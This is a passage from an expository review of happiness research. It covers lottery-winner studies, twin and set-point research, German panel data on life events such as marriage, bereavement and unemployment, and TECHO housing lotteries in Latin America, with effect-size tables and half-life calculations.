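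The researchers compared only people who had the same chance of winning a given prize. In one lottery, a monthly subscription, they matched each winner of a large prize with four players of the same sex and age who had held the same number of tickets that month but had not won a large prize. The other two lotteries were linked to a scratch card that gives some buyers a place on a television show, where a further draw decides how much they win. For these, the researchers compared people who drew large prizes with people who drew small ones in the same year under the same prize plan. They also published their plan of analysis before they saw any answers, so they could not choose their main tests to suit the results.

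The table shows the estimated effect of each $100,000 won.

| Measure | Effect in SD | 95 per cent confidence interval | Effect on the original scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life satisfaction | 0.037 | 0.010 to 0.064 | 0.07 points (0 to 10) |
| Financial satisfaction | 0.067 | 0.043 to 0.091 | 0.09 points (1 to 6) |
| Happiness | 0.016 | −0.011 to 0.043 | 0.03 points (0 to 10) |
| Mental health | 0.013 | −0.018 to 0.044 | 0.07 points (12 to 48) |

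The gains in life satisfaction and financial satisfaction were too large to attribute to chance. The effects on happiness and mental health were positive but could not be distinguished from no change.

A gain of 0.07 points for $100,000 may seem less small when the prize is spread over 20 years, which gives $5,996 a year. The typical household in the sample had a disposable income of $47,000 before the win, so the prize added about 13 per cent to its annual income over that period. Most people would notice a rise like that, though few would expect it to transform their lives.

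Lindqvist and colleagues also estimate that doubling a household's income would raise life satisfaction by about 0.26 SD, or half a point on the scale from 0 to 10. This is close to the difference they find between Swedes whose incomes differ by the same proportion, which suggests that richer people are more satisfied with their lives largely because they have more money. For happiness and mental health, the effect of the prizes was only about a third of what a comparison of richer and poorer people would suggest. They also estimate, from German data in which people with longer commutes are less satisfied, that $100,000 raises satisfaction in the long run about as much as cutting a daily commute by 25 to 40 minutes.

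### Whether the winners' satisfaction faded

Lindqvist and colleagues found no sign that the effect of winning on life satisfaction faded with time, as it should if winners gradually adapted. Among players who had won at least 11 years earlier, the effect was 0.058 SD per $100,000, higher than in the whole sample. The estimated effects on happiness and mental health also tended to rise with the time since the win. Only the effect on financial satisfaction declined.

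Chance decided who won a large prize in a given year, but not whether a person played in 1996 or in 2010. Early winners may have differed from later ones in a way that made money matter more to them, which could hide a gradual decline. To rule this out, researchers would have to question the same winners repeatedly.

The survey also missed the first five years after a win, when we might expect most adaptation. Suppose $100,000 raises life satisfaction by 0.10 SD in the first year, and the effect then drops to 0.037 SD by the fifth year and stays there. The Swedish results would look the same, even though people had adapted to more than half of the improvement. So the study is strong evidence against complete adaptation in life satisfaction, but it doesn't show how much of the early gain was lost.

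The gain in satisfaction may have lasted partly because the money lasted. According to Stockholm University's *A large lottery win makes us more content with life but not necessarily happier*, Lindqvist and his colleagues found no evidence that winners squander their prizes, and most still had a significant part of the money ten years later. Many winners put their money into low-risk investments and worked slightly less. If they had spent everything in the first year and returned to their old level of satisfaction, running out of money would have been a simpler explanation than adaptation.

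### More satisfied, but perhaps no happier

The gap between life satisfaction and happiness in the Swedish results is puzzling, because people's answers to the two questions were highly correlated (0.86). The happiness question was "All things considered, how happy would you say that you are?", which prompts people to judge their lives as well as report their feelings. The mental health questionnaire is a better measure of felt happiness, because people reported how often they had experienced each of 12 good or bad feelings and states in the previous two weeks. It showed the smallest effect of the four measures.

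Financial satisfaction seems to explain most of the gain in life satisfaction. When Lindqvist and colleagues adjusted for it, the effect of a prize on life satisfaction fell by 73 per cent. They could rule out effects as large as the one on financial satisfaction in the seven other areas of life they asked about, including health, friends, relatives and home. There was weak evidence that winners were more satisfied with their spare time. People consider their finances, among other things, when they think about their lives as a whole, and winners had good reason to be pleased with theirs. Their day-to-day feelings may have depended much more on their health and the people around them.

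This pattern could mean that winners adapted emotionally while still judging their lives more favourably, or that the money never did much for their moods. The survey starts five years after the win, so it can't be used to distinguish between these explanations. The effect on happiness also may not be zero, since the confidence interval includes effects slightly larger than the estimate for life satisfaction. Among people who had won at least 11 years earlier, the effect on happiness was 0.038 SD and narrowly missed statistical significance. The gap between the two measures shrinks when the researchers leave out prizes above about $580,000, so it depends partly on a small number of people who won very large prizes.

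The 1978 result is consistent with the Swedish one. Brickman and his colleagues asked about happiness, and the average prize in their study was worth about $1.18 million in 2011 prices. If each $100,000 raises happiness by 0.016 SD, as the Swedish study estimated, winners of that much should be about 0.19 SD happier than other people. The 1978 winners were about 0.17 SD happier. The match is partly luck, because both estimates are imprecise, and it assumes that the last $100,000 of a million-dollar prize raises happiness as much as the first. If the 1978 study had asked about life satisfaction, the Swedish estimate would predict a gap of about 0.44 SD, but a comparison of 22 people with 22 would probably have missed that too.

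### Studies in Britain, Germany, Singapore and the Netherlands

Researchers in other countries have mostly studied smaller prizes over shorter periods. Gardner and Oswald (2006), in *Money and Mental Wellbeing*, used a British panel survey to compare people who had won between £1,000 and £120,000 with people who had won nothing or only a little. They found no benefit in the first year, but the winners had better mental health two years after winning. In 2015 the economists Bénédicte Apouey and Andrew Clark repeated the analysis with more winners and found gains in mental health and life satisfaction after two years. They also found that winners smoked more.

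The effects in these British studies look implausibly large next to the Swedish ones. The table uses the conversions by Lindqvist and colleagues, which assume that a prize's effect is proportional to its size. The table also includes a 2005 Swedish study by the economist Mikael Lindahl.

| Study and outcome | Winners | Average prize | Years after win | Effect per $100,000 in SD | 95 per cent confidence interval |
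|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lindqvist and colleagues, life satisfaction | 2,589 | $106,000 | 5–22 | 0.037 | 0.01 to 0.06 |
| Lindahl, mental health | 626 | $5,600 | 0–12 | 0.28 | 0.04 to 0.52 |
| Gardner and Oswald, mental health | 137 | $8,800 | 2 | 2.95 | 0.90 to 5.01 |
| Apouey and Clark, life satisfaction | 674 | $5,800 | 2 | 1.37 | 0.54 to 2.20 |
| Dutch Postcode Lottery, happiness | 223 | $22,500 | 0.5 | −0.11 | −0.54 to 0.31 |

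Apouey and Clark's estimate implies that $100,000 would raise life satisfaction by more than 1.20 SD, the drop that Diener and colleagues reported for people who became completely disabled. For the prizes people actually won, the implied gain is a more believable 0.08 SD. The first few thousand dollars may also do more good than later ones, but Lindqvist and colleagues calculate that this could explain only a small part of the difference between the studies.

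They think the main problem is sample size. When a study is too small, an estimate has to be unrealistically large to be statistically significant, so significant results tend to exaggerate the true effect. If $100,000 really improved mental health by 0.044 SD, the highest value inside the Swedish confidence interval, a study as imprecise as Lindahl's would detect the effect only 6.5 per cent of the time. Its significant results would overstate the effect nearly sevenfold on average, and 16 per cent of them would point in the wrong direction. The British studies were even less precise.

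The German evidence has changed as the number of winners studied has grown. The World Database of Happiness entry *Study Oswald & Winkelmann (2008)* summarises an early analysis of 198 winners. Compared with people who had won small amounts, those with larger prizes became 0.24 points less satisfied with their lives about six months after the win and 0.28 points less satisfied after about 18 months, but were 0.20 points more satisfied by the third year. None of these changes was statistically significant. *Lottery Wins and Satisfaction* (Oswald and Winkelmann, 2019) included more winners of large prizes and found that a win raised satisfaction with both income and life, especially if the prize was big. According to Newser's *Winning the Lottery Is No Curse*, the 2019 study had 342 winners of at least $2,770, and its results don't show when satisfaction peaks or fades.

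Kim and Oswald argue that many studies have underestimated the benefit of winning because they ignored what people spend on tickets. Someone who wins $1,000 after buying $1,000 worth of tickets is no richer than before. People who win more have usually bought more tickets, so a simple comparison of winners with everyone else mixes the effect of winning with the effect of spending money on tickets. Kim and Oswald therefore asked 5,626 people in Singapore, mostly aged between 50 and 70, about both their winnings and their spending on tickets. Players spent an average of 1,687 Singapore dollars on tickets over a year and won back 353. Winnings had a positive effect on life satisfaction and happiness when the researchers took this spending into account, but no detectable effect on either when they ignored it.

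The correction is sensible, but the effects it produces are hard to believe. People who had won more than 10,000 Singapore dollars (about US$7,200) rated their happiness about 0.64 SD higher than people who had won nothing. Nobody in the sample had won more than about US$22,000, and going by the Swedish results, a prize of that size would raise happiness by less than 0.004 SD. The Singapore survey asked about wins in the past 12 months, so part of the difference may be that people were still enjoying a recent win. If so, people adapt to a win almost completely within a few years, at least in their feelings. But very few people in the sample had won more than 10,000 Singapore dollars, so exaggeration of the kind described above is at least as likely. The Singapore results also reverse the Swedish pattern, with a clearer effect on happiness than on life satisfaction. The Singapore survey asked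 how much of the past 30 days people had felt happy, which makes it harder to attribute the difference to wording.

Spending on tickets can't explain the 1978 result, as Kim and Oswald acknowledge, because those prizes were enormous. It can't explain the Dutch result either, because the Dutch researchers knew how many tickets people had bought.

### When the neighbours win

*The effects of lottery prizes on winners and their neighbors* (Kuhn, Kooreman and colleagues, 2011) examines a lottery that picks a Dutch postcode at random every week. Everyone in the postcode who has a ticket wins cash, and one of them also wins a new BMW. Because a Dutch postcode covers only a small group of homes, people without a ticket may suddenly have several winners as neighbors.

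The study found no evidence that the winners were happier six months later. They spent their extra money mainly on cars and other durable goods, and most of those who won a BMW turned it into cash. Non-participants who lived next door to a winner spent significantly more on cars than other non-participants. According to an earlier version of the paper, which the economist Chris Blattman quotes on his blog, having an immediate neighbour win raised a household's probability of buying a car in the next six months by almost 7 percentage points.

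The neighbours had not become richer, so they probably bought cars because the winners' purchases changed their idea of what a household like theirs should own. Social comparison is supposed to work this way, but buying a car doesn't prove that someone is envious or unhappy. A neighbour's new car might also draw attention to a good model, or remind someone that their own is getting old.

Kim and Oswald suggest that the Dutch winners may have gained little happiness because their prizes were modest and people nearby had also won. The Dutch estimate is too imprecise to test this idea, since its confidence interval runs from a substantial loss of happiness to a substantial gain.

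### From one winner to everyone

A lottery winner becomes richer in absolute terms and also richer than the people around them. Lindqvist and colleagues say their data can't separate these two effects, so it isn't clear how far their results apply to a society where everyone becomes richer together. In the worst case, the whole gain in life satisfaction came from being better off than other people and would disappear if everybody won. The importance of financial satisfaction makes this a real possibility, because people may judge their finances largely by what others have. But the prizes also paid for time off work and provided savings against bad luck, and those benefits don't depend on the neighbours being poorer.

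The Swedish winners were also fairly comfortable before they won. They lived in a rich country, and their incomes were slightly above the national average for people of their age and sex. Their response to extra money is weak evidence of what better conditions would do for people who are hungry or homeless. Experiments with cash grants and housing are better suited to that question.

The lottery gave winners only money, and they had to improve the rest of their lives themselves with whatever they could buy. In earlier research on Swedish lottery players, Lindqvist and his colleagues found little evidence that prizes changed the winners' health or how their children fared. A planner who could cure a chronic illness or give lonely people good company would improve conditions that the prize money mostly didn't change. The small effect of a windfall on felt happiness is therefore a poor guide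 to how much such a planner could achieve.

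## Set points and life events in twin studies and panel surveys

In 1996 two psychologists at the University of Minnesota proposed, based on a study of twins, that some people are lastingly happier than others mostly because of their genes. This would explain why such differences persist even if better conditions never make people happier for long. Other researchers have tested the proposal with panel surveys, which record how satisfied the same people are year after year, including before and after a wedding, a death or the loss of a job.

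### Twins and the idea of a set point

Heritability is the share of the differences between people in a population that comes from differences in their genes. Researchers can estimate it from twins because identical twins have the same genes, while fraternal twins share on average about half of the genes that vary between people. If growing up in one home makes both kinds of twins equally alike, any extra similarity between identical twins must be genetic. The simplest estimate doubles the gap between the two correlations:

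heritability = 2 × (correlation between identical twins − correlation between fraternal twins)

Suppose the happiness scores of identical twins correlate at 0.40 and those of fraternal twins at 0.22. Heritability is then 36 per cent. The shared home accounts for another 4 per cent, the part of the identical twins' similarity that genes don't explain. The other 60 per cent comes from whatever differs between identical twins, including their separate experiences and errors in measuring their happiness.

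Lykken and Tellegen (1996), in *Happiness is a Stochastic Phenomenon*, used a questionnaire to study well-being in several thousand middle-aged twins. They attributed between 44 and 52 per cent of the differences in well-being to genes. Income, education, marital status and religious commitment each explained no more than about 3 per cent. A twin's well-being predicted a person's own well-being better than that person's circumstances did.

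A single questionnaire mixes a person's usual level of happiness with the effects of a good or bad week, so Lykken and Tellegen retested smaller groups of twins 4.5 and 10 years later. Suppose people's own scores ten years apart correlate at 0.50, and one identical twin's score correlates at 0.40 with the other twin's score ten years later. A twin's earlier score then predicts a person's later score 80 per cent as well as the person's own earlier score does. If only genes make the twins alike, they account for about 80 per cent of the variation in people's lasting level of happiness. Lykken and Tellegen's estimate was close to this. They inferred that each person has an inherited set point, and that chance events move their happiness above or below it for a while. They even raised the possibility that "trying to be happier is as futile as trying to be taller" (quoted in Luhmann and Intelisano).

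Luhmann and Intelisano later put the average heritability of well-being at 30 to 40 per cent, slightly below that of personality traits. Studies of mood at a particular moment give estimates of 0 to 35 per cent, while studies of people's long-term level give 70 to 95 per cent. The lower average can be consistent with the high long-term estimates because well-being on any one occasion also reflects temporary influences. According to a meta-analysis that Luhmann and Intelisano cite, stable influences account for 52 per cent of the differences in life satisfaction on a single occasion. If genes explain 80 per cent of that stable part, they explain about 42 per cent of the total, which is close to the average estimate.

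The same meta-analysis found that stable influences account for 83 per cent of the differences in personality, so happiness is much less fixed than personality. The twin data can't show that people return to a set point after their lives change, because Lykken and Tellegen did not follow the twins through particular events.

### Why a heritable trait can still change

Lykken and Tellegen's comparison with height undermines their conclusion. In well-fed populations, genes explain roughly 80 per cent of the differences in height. Yet the NCD Risk Factor Collaboration estimated in 2016 that South Korean women born in 1996 were about 20 centimetres taller than those born a century earlier. Changes in diet and health probably explain the increase, since genes can hardly have changed in that time.

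Heritability describes differences between people who live under a given range of conditions. If every child in a village eats more and grows 10 centimetres taller than they otherwise would have, the same families are still the tallest and the correlations between twins stay the same. Heritability could therefore be 80 per cent both before and after the change in diet. It can even rise as conditions improve, because once all the children eat equally well, food no longer explains why some are taller than others, and genes account for a larger share of the remaining differences. Luhmann and Intelisano make the same point about happiness, whose heritability looks higher in populations where people live in similar circumstances.

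Genes can also act through circumstances. A sociable child may make friends easily and be happier for it, and that happiness would count as genetic in a twin study. But a lonely adult who made good friends in some other way might benefit just as much.

Comparisons between countries suggest that conditions outside the range of a typical twin study matter a great deal. Diener and colleagues report that around 2000, average life satisfaction on a scale from 1 to 10 was 7.85 in Canada and 4.65 in Russia. Researchers at *The Economist* explained 85 per cent of such differences with nine characteristics of a country, including income per person, life expectancy and political stability. Culture may account for part of the gap, but genetic differences in set points alone would leave most of it unexplained.

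### The division into 50, 10 and 40 per cent

In 2005 Sonja Lyubomirsky, Kennon Sheldon and David Schkade attributed 50 per cent of the differences in people's happiness to a genetic set point, 10 per cent to their circumstances and 40 per cent to intentional activity, meaning what people choose to do and how they choose to think. Popular books and talks turned this into the claim that 40 per cent of your happiness is under your control.

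The psychologists Nicholas Brown and Julia Rohrer criticised the division in detail in 2020. They pointed out that the 40 per cent was only what remained after subtracting the other two figures from 100, so it includes measurement error and everything else nobody had measured. They also objected that figures about differences between people don't measure how much any one person can change. Sheldon and Lyubomirsky agreed with many of the criticisms. They still maintained that people can make themselves lastingly happier through what they do, but conceded that the effects may be weaker than they had first believed.

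The 10 per cent attributed to circumstances is just as easy to misread. Luhmann and Intelisano note that income correlates with well-being at about 0.30, which means it explains only 9 per cent of the differences between people. But if that correlation reflected the effect of income, somebody two SD above the average income would be 1.2 SD happier than somebody two SD below it, a difference as large as the effect of complete disability reported earlier. Disability explains very little of the variation in a population because it is rare. If 1 per cent of people are completely disabled and each is 1.2 SD less satisfied as a result, disability explains about 1.4 per cent of the differences in satisfaction. A condition that nobody has yet experienced explains none of these differences, even if it would make people much more satisfied.

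### Personality and the usual run of events

Set-point theory needs a mechanism that brings people back to their old level of happiness. In 1989 the Australian researchers Bruce Headey and Alexander Wearing proposed one, which they called dynamic equilibrium theory. In this theory, each person has a usual level of happiness and a usual pattern of good and bad events, both of which depend partly on personality. Outgoing people tend to have more good events, and anxious people more bad ones. An event changes a person's happiness only if it departs from their usual pattern. A promotion would do little for someone who gets good news every month, but it would cheer up someone who seldom gets any. After a while, personality brings both events and happiness back to normal.

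Headey and Wearing followed a panel of Australians for eight years and found that most people reacted strongly to events and then returned to their earlier level. But they combined many kinds of events, some of them probably unimportant. A well-known 1996 study has the same weakness. It found that only events from the previous three months predicted how happy people were, and concluded that the effects of most events wear off within that time. Luhmann and Intelisano reject this conclusion because the study counted each person's events and compared people with one another, rather than tracking each person's happiness before and after an event.

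### Six events in a German panel

The German Socio-Economic Panel has asked a large sample of people every year since 1984 how satisfied they are with their lives, on a scale from 0 to 10. Clark, Diener and colleagues (2008), in *Lags and Leads in Life Satisfaction*, used its first twenty years, with more than 130,000 annual answers from people in West Germany. They compared each person with themselves in other years, so that naturally cheerful people could not distort the results. In outline, they assumed that:

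satisfaction this year = the person's usual level + effect of the time since the event + effect of other circumstances + chance

If people adapt completely, the effect of an event should shrink until it is indistinguishable from zero. The researchers separately estimated the effect of events that had not yet happened. The table gives their results in points, first for men and then for women. An asterisk marks an effect that is not statistically significant at the 5 per cent level.

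| Event | Year before | First year | Third year | After five years or more | How long the effect lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marriage | +0.32 / +0.20 | +0.31 / +0.39 | +0.02* / −0.01* | −0.08* / −0.16 | About two years |
| Birth of a child | +0.10 / +0.20 | +0.06* / +0.18 | −0.16 / −0.20 | −0.06* / −0.05* | A gain of about a year for women, then a small loss for both sexes until about the fifth year |
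| Divorce | −0.49 / −0.02* | −0.07* / −0.05* | +0.21* / −0.05* | +0.56 / +0.30 | The loss comes before the divorce |
| Death of a partner | −0.14* / −0.53 | −1.02 / −1.02 | −0.27* / 0.00* | +0.31 / +0.32 | About two years |
| Layoff | −0.16 / −0.14* | −0.25 / −0.14 | +0.01* / +0.08* | +0.06* / 0.00* | Two years for men, one for women |
| Unemployment | −0.27 / −0.23 | −0.76 / −0.53 | −0.59 / −0.34 | −0.52 / −0.15* | No clear recovery for men; some for women after four years |
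| Complete disability (separate study) | – | – | – | – | A drop of about 2.2 points, with little recovery over seven years |

The standard deviation (SD) of these answers is about 1.8 points, so losing a partner lowers satisfaction by nearly 0.6 SD in the first year, and getting married raises it by about 0.2 SD. The figure in the last row is 1.20 SD converted into points, and comes from research by Richard Lucas that Diener and colleagues describe. The layoffs row covers everyone who lost a job through dismissal or a plant closing, including people who soon found another, whereas the unemployment row covers people only while they are unemployed.

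Clark and colleagues conclude that people adapt completely to every event they studied except unemployment. Their evidence on bereavement is weaker than this conclusion suggests, because they had only 45 answers from men widowed between four and five years earlier. A lasting drop in satisfaction would have to be large to show up in so small a group.

Earlier analyses of the same survey, by some of the same researchers, had found slower and less complete adaptation. *Reexamining Adaptation and the Set Point Model of Happiness* (Lucas, Clark and colleagues, 2003) followed more than 24,000 people over 15 years and, like the later study, found that the average gain from marriage soon faded. But according to Diener and colleagues, widows and widowers took about eight years to recover almost completely. Lucas also found lasting drops in satisfaction after divorce. Gardner and Oswald, by contrast,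 found that divorced people in Britain ended up more satisfied than before.

The two German studies probably disagree because of their statistical models, particularly the years each model uses as a baseline. Both studies have the same four authors, so a difference in outlook is an unlikely explanation. Choosing the baseline years is a problem in all such studies.

Averages also conceal wide differences between people. Changes in satisfaction after marriage varied nearly as much from person to person as satisfaction itself had varied beforehand. Many years after the wedding, some people were still well above their earlier level and others were well below it. People who had been less satisfied before they married tended to gain more, perhaps because they had had less company and support. Few of these people followed the average pattern of returning to their earlier level.

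### Unemployment and disability

The table understates the harm of unemployment because Clark and colleagues compare unemployed people with people who are neither working nor looking for work. Men with a job score 0.23 points higher than that comparison group, so a man who goes from work to unemployment loses about 0.99 points in the first year. For women, the loss is about 0.55 points. These figures mostly exclude the effect of lost pay, because Clark and colleagues controlled for household income. Men who were still unemployed after four years were no more satisfied than at the start, although very few stayed unemployed that long.

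*Does it Really Feel the Same?* (Luhmann and Eid, 2009) used the German survey to study people who went through the same event several times. Their satisfaction fell further with each new spell of unemployment, but people going through a second divorce were more satisfied than they had been at the first. According to Diener and colleagues, unemployment also seems to lower people's satisfaction even after they have found work, which no theory of adaptation explains very well.

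People with low satisfaction are more likely to lose their jobs, and people who dislike a job may leave it, so part of the unemployed's lower satisfaction could precede their unemployment. *Job displacement and subjective well-being* describes a way to avoid this problem by looking only at workers who lost their jobs because their company closed. Unemployment lowered their satisfaction too.

A more recent German study found less harm from unemployment. According to PsyPost's *Happiness and life events*, unemployment caused only small, temporary losses, and it had done more damage in the 1990s and early 2000s, when far more Germans were out of work. The researchers thought finding a new job was probably easier in later years. This makes the loss look less like a permanent shift in people's set point and more like a reaction to a problem that can last a long time. The study found the largest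 losses after the death of a partner or child, and no clear effect of divorce.

The evidence that disability does lasting harm is more consistent than the evidence on how far people recover. Lucas found very little recovery in German and British surveys that followed people for an average of seven years after they became disabled. But in 2008 Andrew Oswald and Nattavudh Powdthavee used the British survey to estimate that people recover about 30 per cent of the initial loss if their disability is severe, and about 50 per cent if it is moderate. If the 30 per cent estimate applied to the completely disabled people in Lucas's study, they would still be more than 0.8 SD below their old level, about as far as the accident victims in the 1978 study were below the controls.

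In a survey of Swiss households, *Testing Set-Point Theory in a Swiss National Sample* (Anusic, Yap and Lucas, 2014) also found marked changes in satisfaction after major events. Some of these changes lasted, including those after disability.

People in these situations recover more than they expect. In *(Mis-)Predicted Subjective Well-Being Following Life Events*, Stutzer and Odermatt (2017) compared the life satisfaction people forecast in their first interview after an event with what they reported five years later. The forecasts were systematically wrong, at least partly because people did not foresee how much they would adapt to widowhood, unemployment, disability or marriage. People can therefore misjudge how much a change will matter to them later, even when it still affects them.

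### What happens to felt happiness

Nearly all of these results concern life satisfaction. The German survey has asked about happiness, sadness, anxiety and anger only since 2007, too late for most of the studies above. *Subjective well-being and adaptation to life events* (Luhmann, Hofmann and colleagues, 2012) compared life satisfaction with felt happiness by combining 188 publications covering 65,911 people and eight events. Most events had stronger and more consistent effects on people's judgements of their lives than on their feelings. An earlier version of the analysis, in Luhmann's *Can Happiness Change?* (2010), suggests that feelings may also recover faster, though most adaptation took longer than the few months that earlier researchers had assumed.

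The difference between life satisfaction and daily mood is clearest for unemployment. In 2010 Andreas Knabe and three other German economists asked employed and unemployed people how they had felt during each activity of the previous day. The unemployed were less satisfied with their lives and enjoyed the same activities less. But they spent more of the day on things that people enjoy more than working, and over the whole day they felt about as good as people with jobs. The study shows that a lasting loss of life satisfaction need not mean that people's days are less pleasant, but it compared different people at one time, so it can't show that anyone's feelings had recovered.

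The death of someone close affects both kinds of measure. Asselmann and Specht (2023) studied 989 Germans who had lost a partner and 276 who had lost a child, and found very large effects on their well-being. *Repeated Bereavement Takes Its Toll on Subjective Well-Being* summarizes the 2012 meta-analysis as showing that the death of a spouse, divorce and unemployment lead to lasting declines on both. That is a little stronger than Luhmann and Intelisano's reading of the evidence, which is that people mostly adapt to divorce within a few years.

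These results give some support to the suspicion that the Swedish lottery winners judged their lives more favourably without feeling much better from day to day. They also mean that the treadmill theory may be more accurate about moods than about life satisfaction.

### How a study can create adaptation or hide it

The choice of baseline can make people appear to adapt. In Clark and colleagues' results, German men were already 0.32 points more satisfied in the year before their wedding, about as much as in the year after it. A researcher who used the year before as the baseline would conclude that marriage does nothing for men at first and then makes them less satisfied. Many couples also live together before they marry, so their satisfaction before the wedding is a poor guide to how satisfied they would have been alone.

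Divorce creates the opposite problem. Men were 0.49 points below their usual level in the year before a divorce, and women were at their lowest one to two years before it, so almost any later level looks like a recovery. This may also bias Clark and colleagues' estimates. They calculated the effects before and after each event separately, so the baseline for the later effects includes the unhappy end of a marriage or the months before a partner died. This could be one reason divorced and widowed people seem to end up more satisfied than they were before. It would also make the long-run effect of marriage look worse than it is, because the baseline includes the happy year of the engagement.

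Even a well-chosen baseline can become outdated, because satisfaction may change with age whether or not the event happens. A 2012 study by Stevie Yap, Ivana Anusic and Lucas found that married people returned to their old level of satisfaction, as in earlier studies, while a matched group of unmarried people declined. The fading of the gain from marriage may therefore be partly the ordinary decline of satisfaction at that age. For example, suppose a woman rates her life 7.2 before she marries, 7.6 just afterwards and 7.2 again five years later. If similar women who stayed single fell from 7.2 to 6.9 over the same years, she is 0.3 points better off than she would otherwise have been, although she seems to have adapted completely.

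Selection can also distort the results, because comparing people only with themselves does not fully account for who remains in a situation. Clark and colleagues had 1,089 answers from men in their first year of unemployment, 337 from men in their second and only 39 from men in their fifth. If the men who suffer most try hardest to find work, those who remain will mind unemployment least, and the group will seem to adapt even if no individual does. If employers instead hire the men who cope best, the group will seem to get worse. Estimates for marriage have a similar problem because they apply only to couples who stay together, and unhappy marriages are more likely to end.

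An annual survey can also miss the worst of a loss. It may interview one person a week after a death and another eleven months after, and record both as being in the first year. *Zooming in on Life Events* (2012) dated events to within 3 months instead of 12 and got a clearer picture of adaptation, particularly after bad events. Averaging over a whole year makes the initial shock look smaller, so the recovery from it looks smaller too.

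### Whether to revise set-point theory or replace it

By 2006 Diener and colleagues thought the treadmill theory needed five revisions:

1. People's set points are usually above neutral.
2. Set points differ between people, partly because of inherited temperament.
3. A person may have separate set points for pleasant feelings, unpleasant feelings and life satisfaction.
4. A set point can change.
5. People differ in how far they adapt to the same event.

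The fourth point, that a person's long-term satisfaction can change, is the most damaging to the original theory. Besides the evidence on unemployment and disability, it rests on a 2005 study by Frank Fujita and Diener, who followed a large sample of Germans for 17 years and compared each person's average satisfaction in the first five years with their average in the last five. About 24 per cent of people had changed significantly, and 9 per cent had changed by roughly two standard deviations or more. Some of the smaller changes are probably due to chance, since testing thousands of people will always flag a few who have not really changed, but a lasting shift of two standard deviations is too large to dismiss as chance. Luhmann and Intelisano report that other long studies also find lasting changes in about a fifth of people.

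Set-point theory is harder to defend if people's set points can change and they don't always return to them. Headey, who had helped develop the theory, decided that it should be replaced by one that could explain change as well as stability. In 2008 he still gave personality a large role, suggesting that people who are both outgoing and calm are more likely than others to have unusually long runs of good events, which can permanently raise their satisfaction. Later he put more weight on people's choices, including whom they marry, how they balance work with leisure, how much they exercise and whether they volunteer. He found that people whose choices changed also tended to change in satisfaction. But changes in satisfaction may cause some of the changes in choices, because someone who is becoming happier for other reasons may well start to go out more.

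The Australian psychologist Robert Cummins has made the best case for keeping a modified set point. He limits it to mood and compares it to the control of body temperature. In his theory, each person's mood normally stays within an inherited range, perhaps between 70 and 80 on a scale up to 100. Habit, ways of thinking, money and close relationships all help to keep it there. A severe enough problem can overwhelm these defences and push mood out of the range until the problem eases or the defences recover. The theory fits the evidence that some people remain dissatisfied while they are unemployed, and that events affect feelings less than they affect life satisfaction. Luhmann and Intelisano think Headey and Cummins may both be right, because Headey studied life satisfaction and Cummins wrote mainly about mood.

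However, Cummins's theory is difficult to refute. It can explain any lasting change as a failure of the defences, unless someone states beforehand how severe a problem must be to cause one. Some of the evidence also fits it badly. If mood has an inherited range and life satisfaction is freer to change, people's rank order should be more stable for mood than for life satisfaction. In an Australian panel that Diener and colleagues describe, answers eight years apart correlated at 0.43 for life satisfaction and 0.48 for unpleasant feelings, but at only 0.23 for pleasant ones. People's usual level of distress seems fairly stable, while their usual level of enjoyment seems to change a good deal.

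Cummins's theory predicts that removing a serious and continuing problem will raise people's mood back into their normal range and keep it there, while further comforts for people already within that range will have little lasting effect. The panel surveys can't test the second part well, because the only clearly welcome events in the German study were marriage and the birth of a child, and both bring new work and worries.

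## Experiments that gave people money or better housing

Researchers have also studied people chosen at random to receive a house, a single cash gift or a monthly income. Many recipients were far poorer than the Swedish lottery winners, and some received help for years, so these trials come closest to what a powerful benefactor might do.

### Houses in Latin American slums

TECHO, a Latin American charity, builds simple houses for families in the poorest informal settlements. A TECHO house measures 18 square metres and has solid walls, a tin roof and a floor raised off the ground, but no kitchen, bathroom or running water. It costs less than $1,000, and the family pays a tenth of the cost. Typical homes in these settlements have dirt floors and walls of cardboard, tin or plastic.

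TECHO couldn't afford to house everyone, so it held a lottery among the eligible families in each settlement. Galiani, Gertler and Undurraga (2015), in *The Half-Life of Happiness*, used these lotteries to study 2,373 households in 74 settlements in El Salvador, Mexico and Uruguay. TECHO offered a house to 57 per cent of the households, but about one in seven of those could not pay their share and did not get one. Survey firms interviewed lottery winners and losers about a month before building began and again afterwards. The interviewers never mentioned TECHO, so that people would not feel obliged to sound grateful.

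TECHO built the houses in two phases, but the later interviews took place at the same time in each country. By then, winners in 45 settlements had been in their houses for 16 months on average, and winners in the other 29 for 24 months. The researchers measured fading by comparing these two groups. The table shows how many more of the winners than of the losers were satisfied or very satisfied.

| Satisfied with | Losers | Winners' gain at 16 months | Winners' gain at 24 months | Share of gain gone |
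|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of life | 53% | 20 points | 8 points | 60% |
| Floor | 37% | 20 points | 15 points | 25% (could be chance) |
| Walls | 30% | 29 points | 13 points | 55% |
| Roof | 32% | 29 points | 17 points | 41% |
| Protection from rain | 29% | 25 points | 13 points | 48% |

When the researchers used all four possible answers instead of splitting people into satisfied and not satisfied, the gain in satisfaction with quality of life fell from 0.48 to 0.25 SD. According to their appendix, the question was about the family's quality of life "in that house", which is narrower than the usual question about life satisfaction.

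Galiani and colleagues conclude that even very poor people adapt to better housing, though not completely. The remaining gain matched the difference in satisfaction between slum dwellers whose monthly incomes differed by about $125 per person, more than twice the average income of $55. It was also nearly seven times the gain in life satisfaction that $100,000 brought to Swedish lottery players, although the two surveys asked different questions.

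### What the half-life would be

A half-life is the time in which half of something disappears. If the gain in satisfaction fades towards zero at a constant rate, then:

gain after t months = gain at the start × (1/2)^(t/h)

where h is the half-life. The gain in satisfaction with quality of life fell from 20 points to 8 in eight months, so:

h = 8 × log 2 ÷ log (20/8) ≈ 6 months

At that rate, 2 points would be left three years after the move and half a point after four. The half-life is about 8.5 months when the figures are in standard deviations. The half-life also varies between countries.

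| Country | Months in the house | Gain in satisfaction with quality of life | Half-life |
|---|---|---|---|
| El Salvador | 17 and 25 | 25 points, then 12 | 7.6 months |
| Uruguay | 17 and 27 | 13 points, then 6 | 9.0 months |
| Mexico | 15 and 20 | 22 points, then 8 | 3.4 months |

The half-life can't have been six months throughout the period. At that rate, a gain of 20 points at 16 months implies a gain of 50 points at 8 months and 125 points on the day the families moved in. The gain can't have exceeded 47 points, because 53 per cent of the losers were satisfied anyway. If part of the gain is permanent, the problem is worse, because the rest would have to fade even faster.

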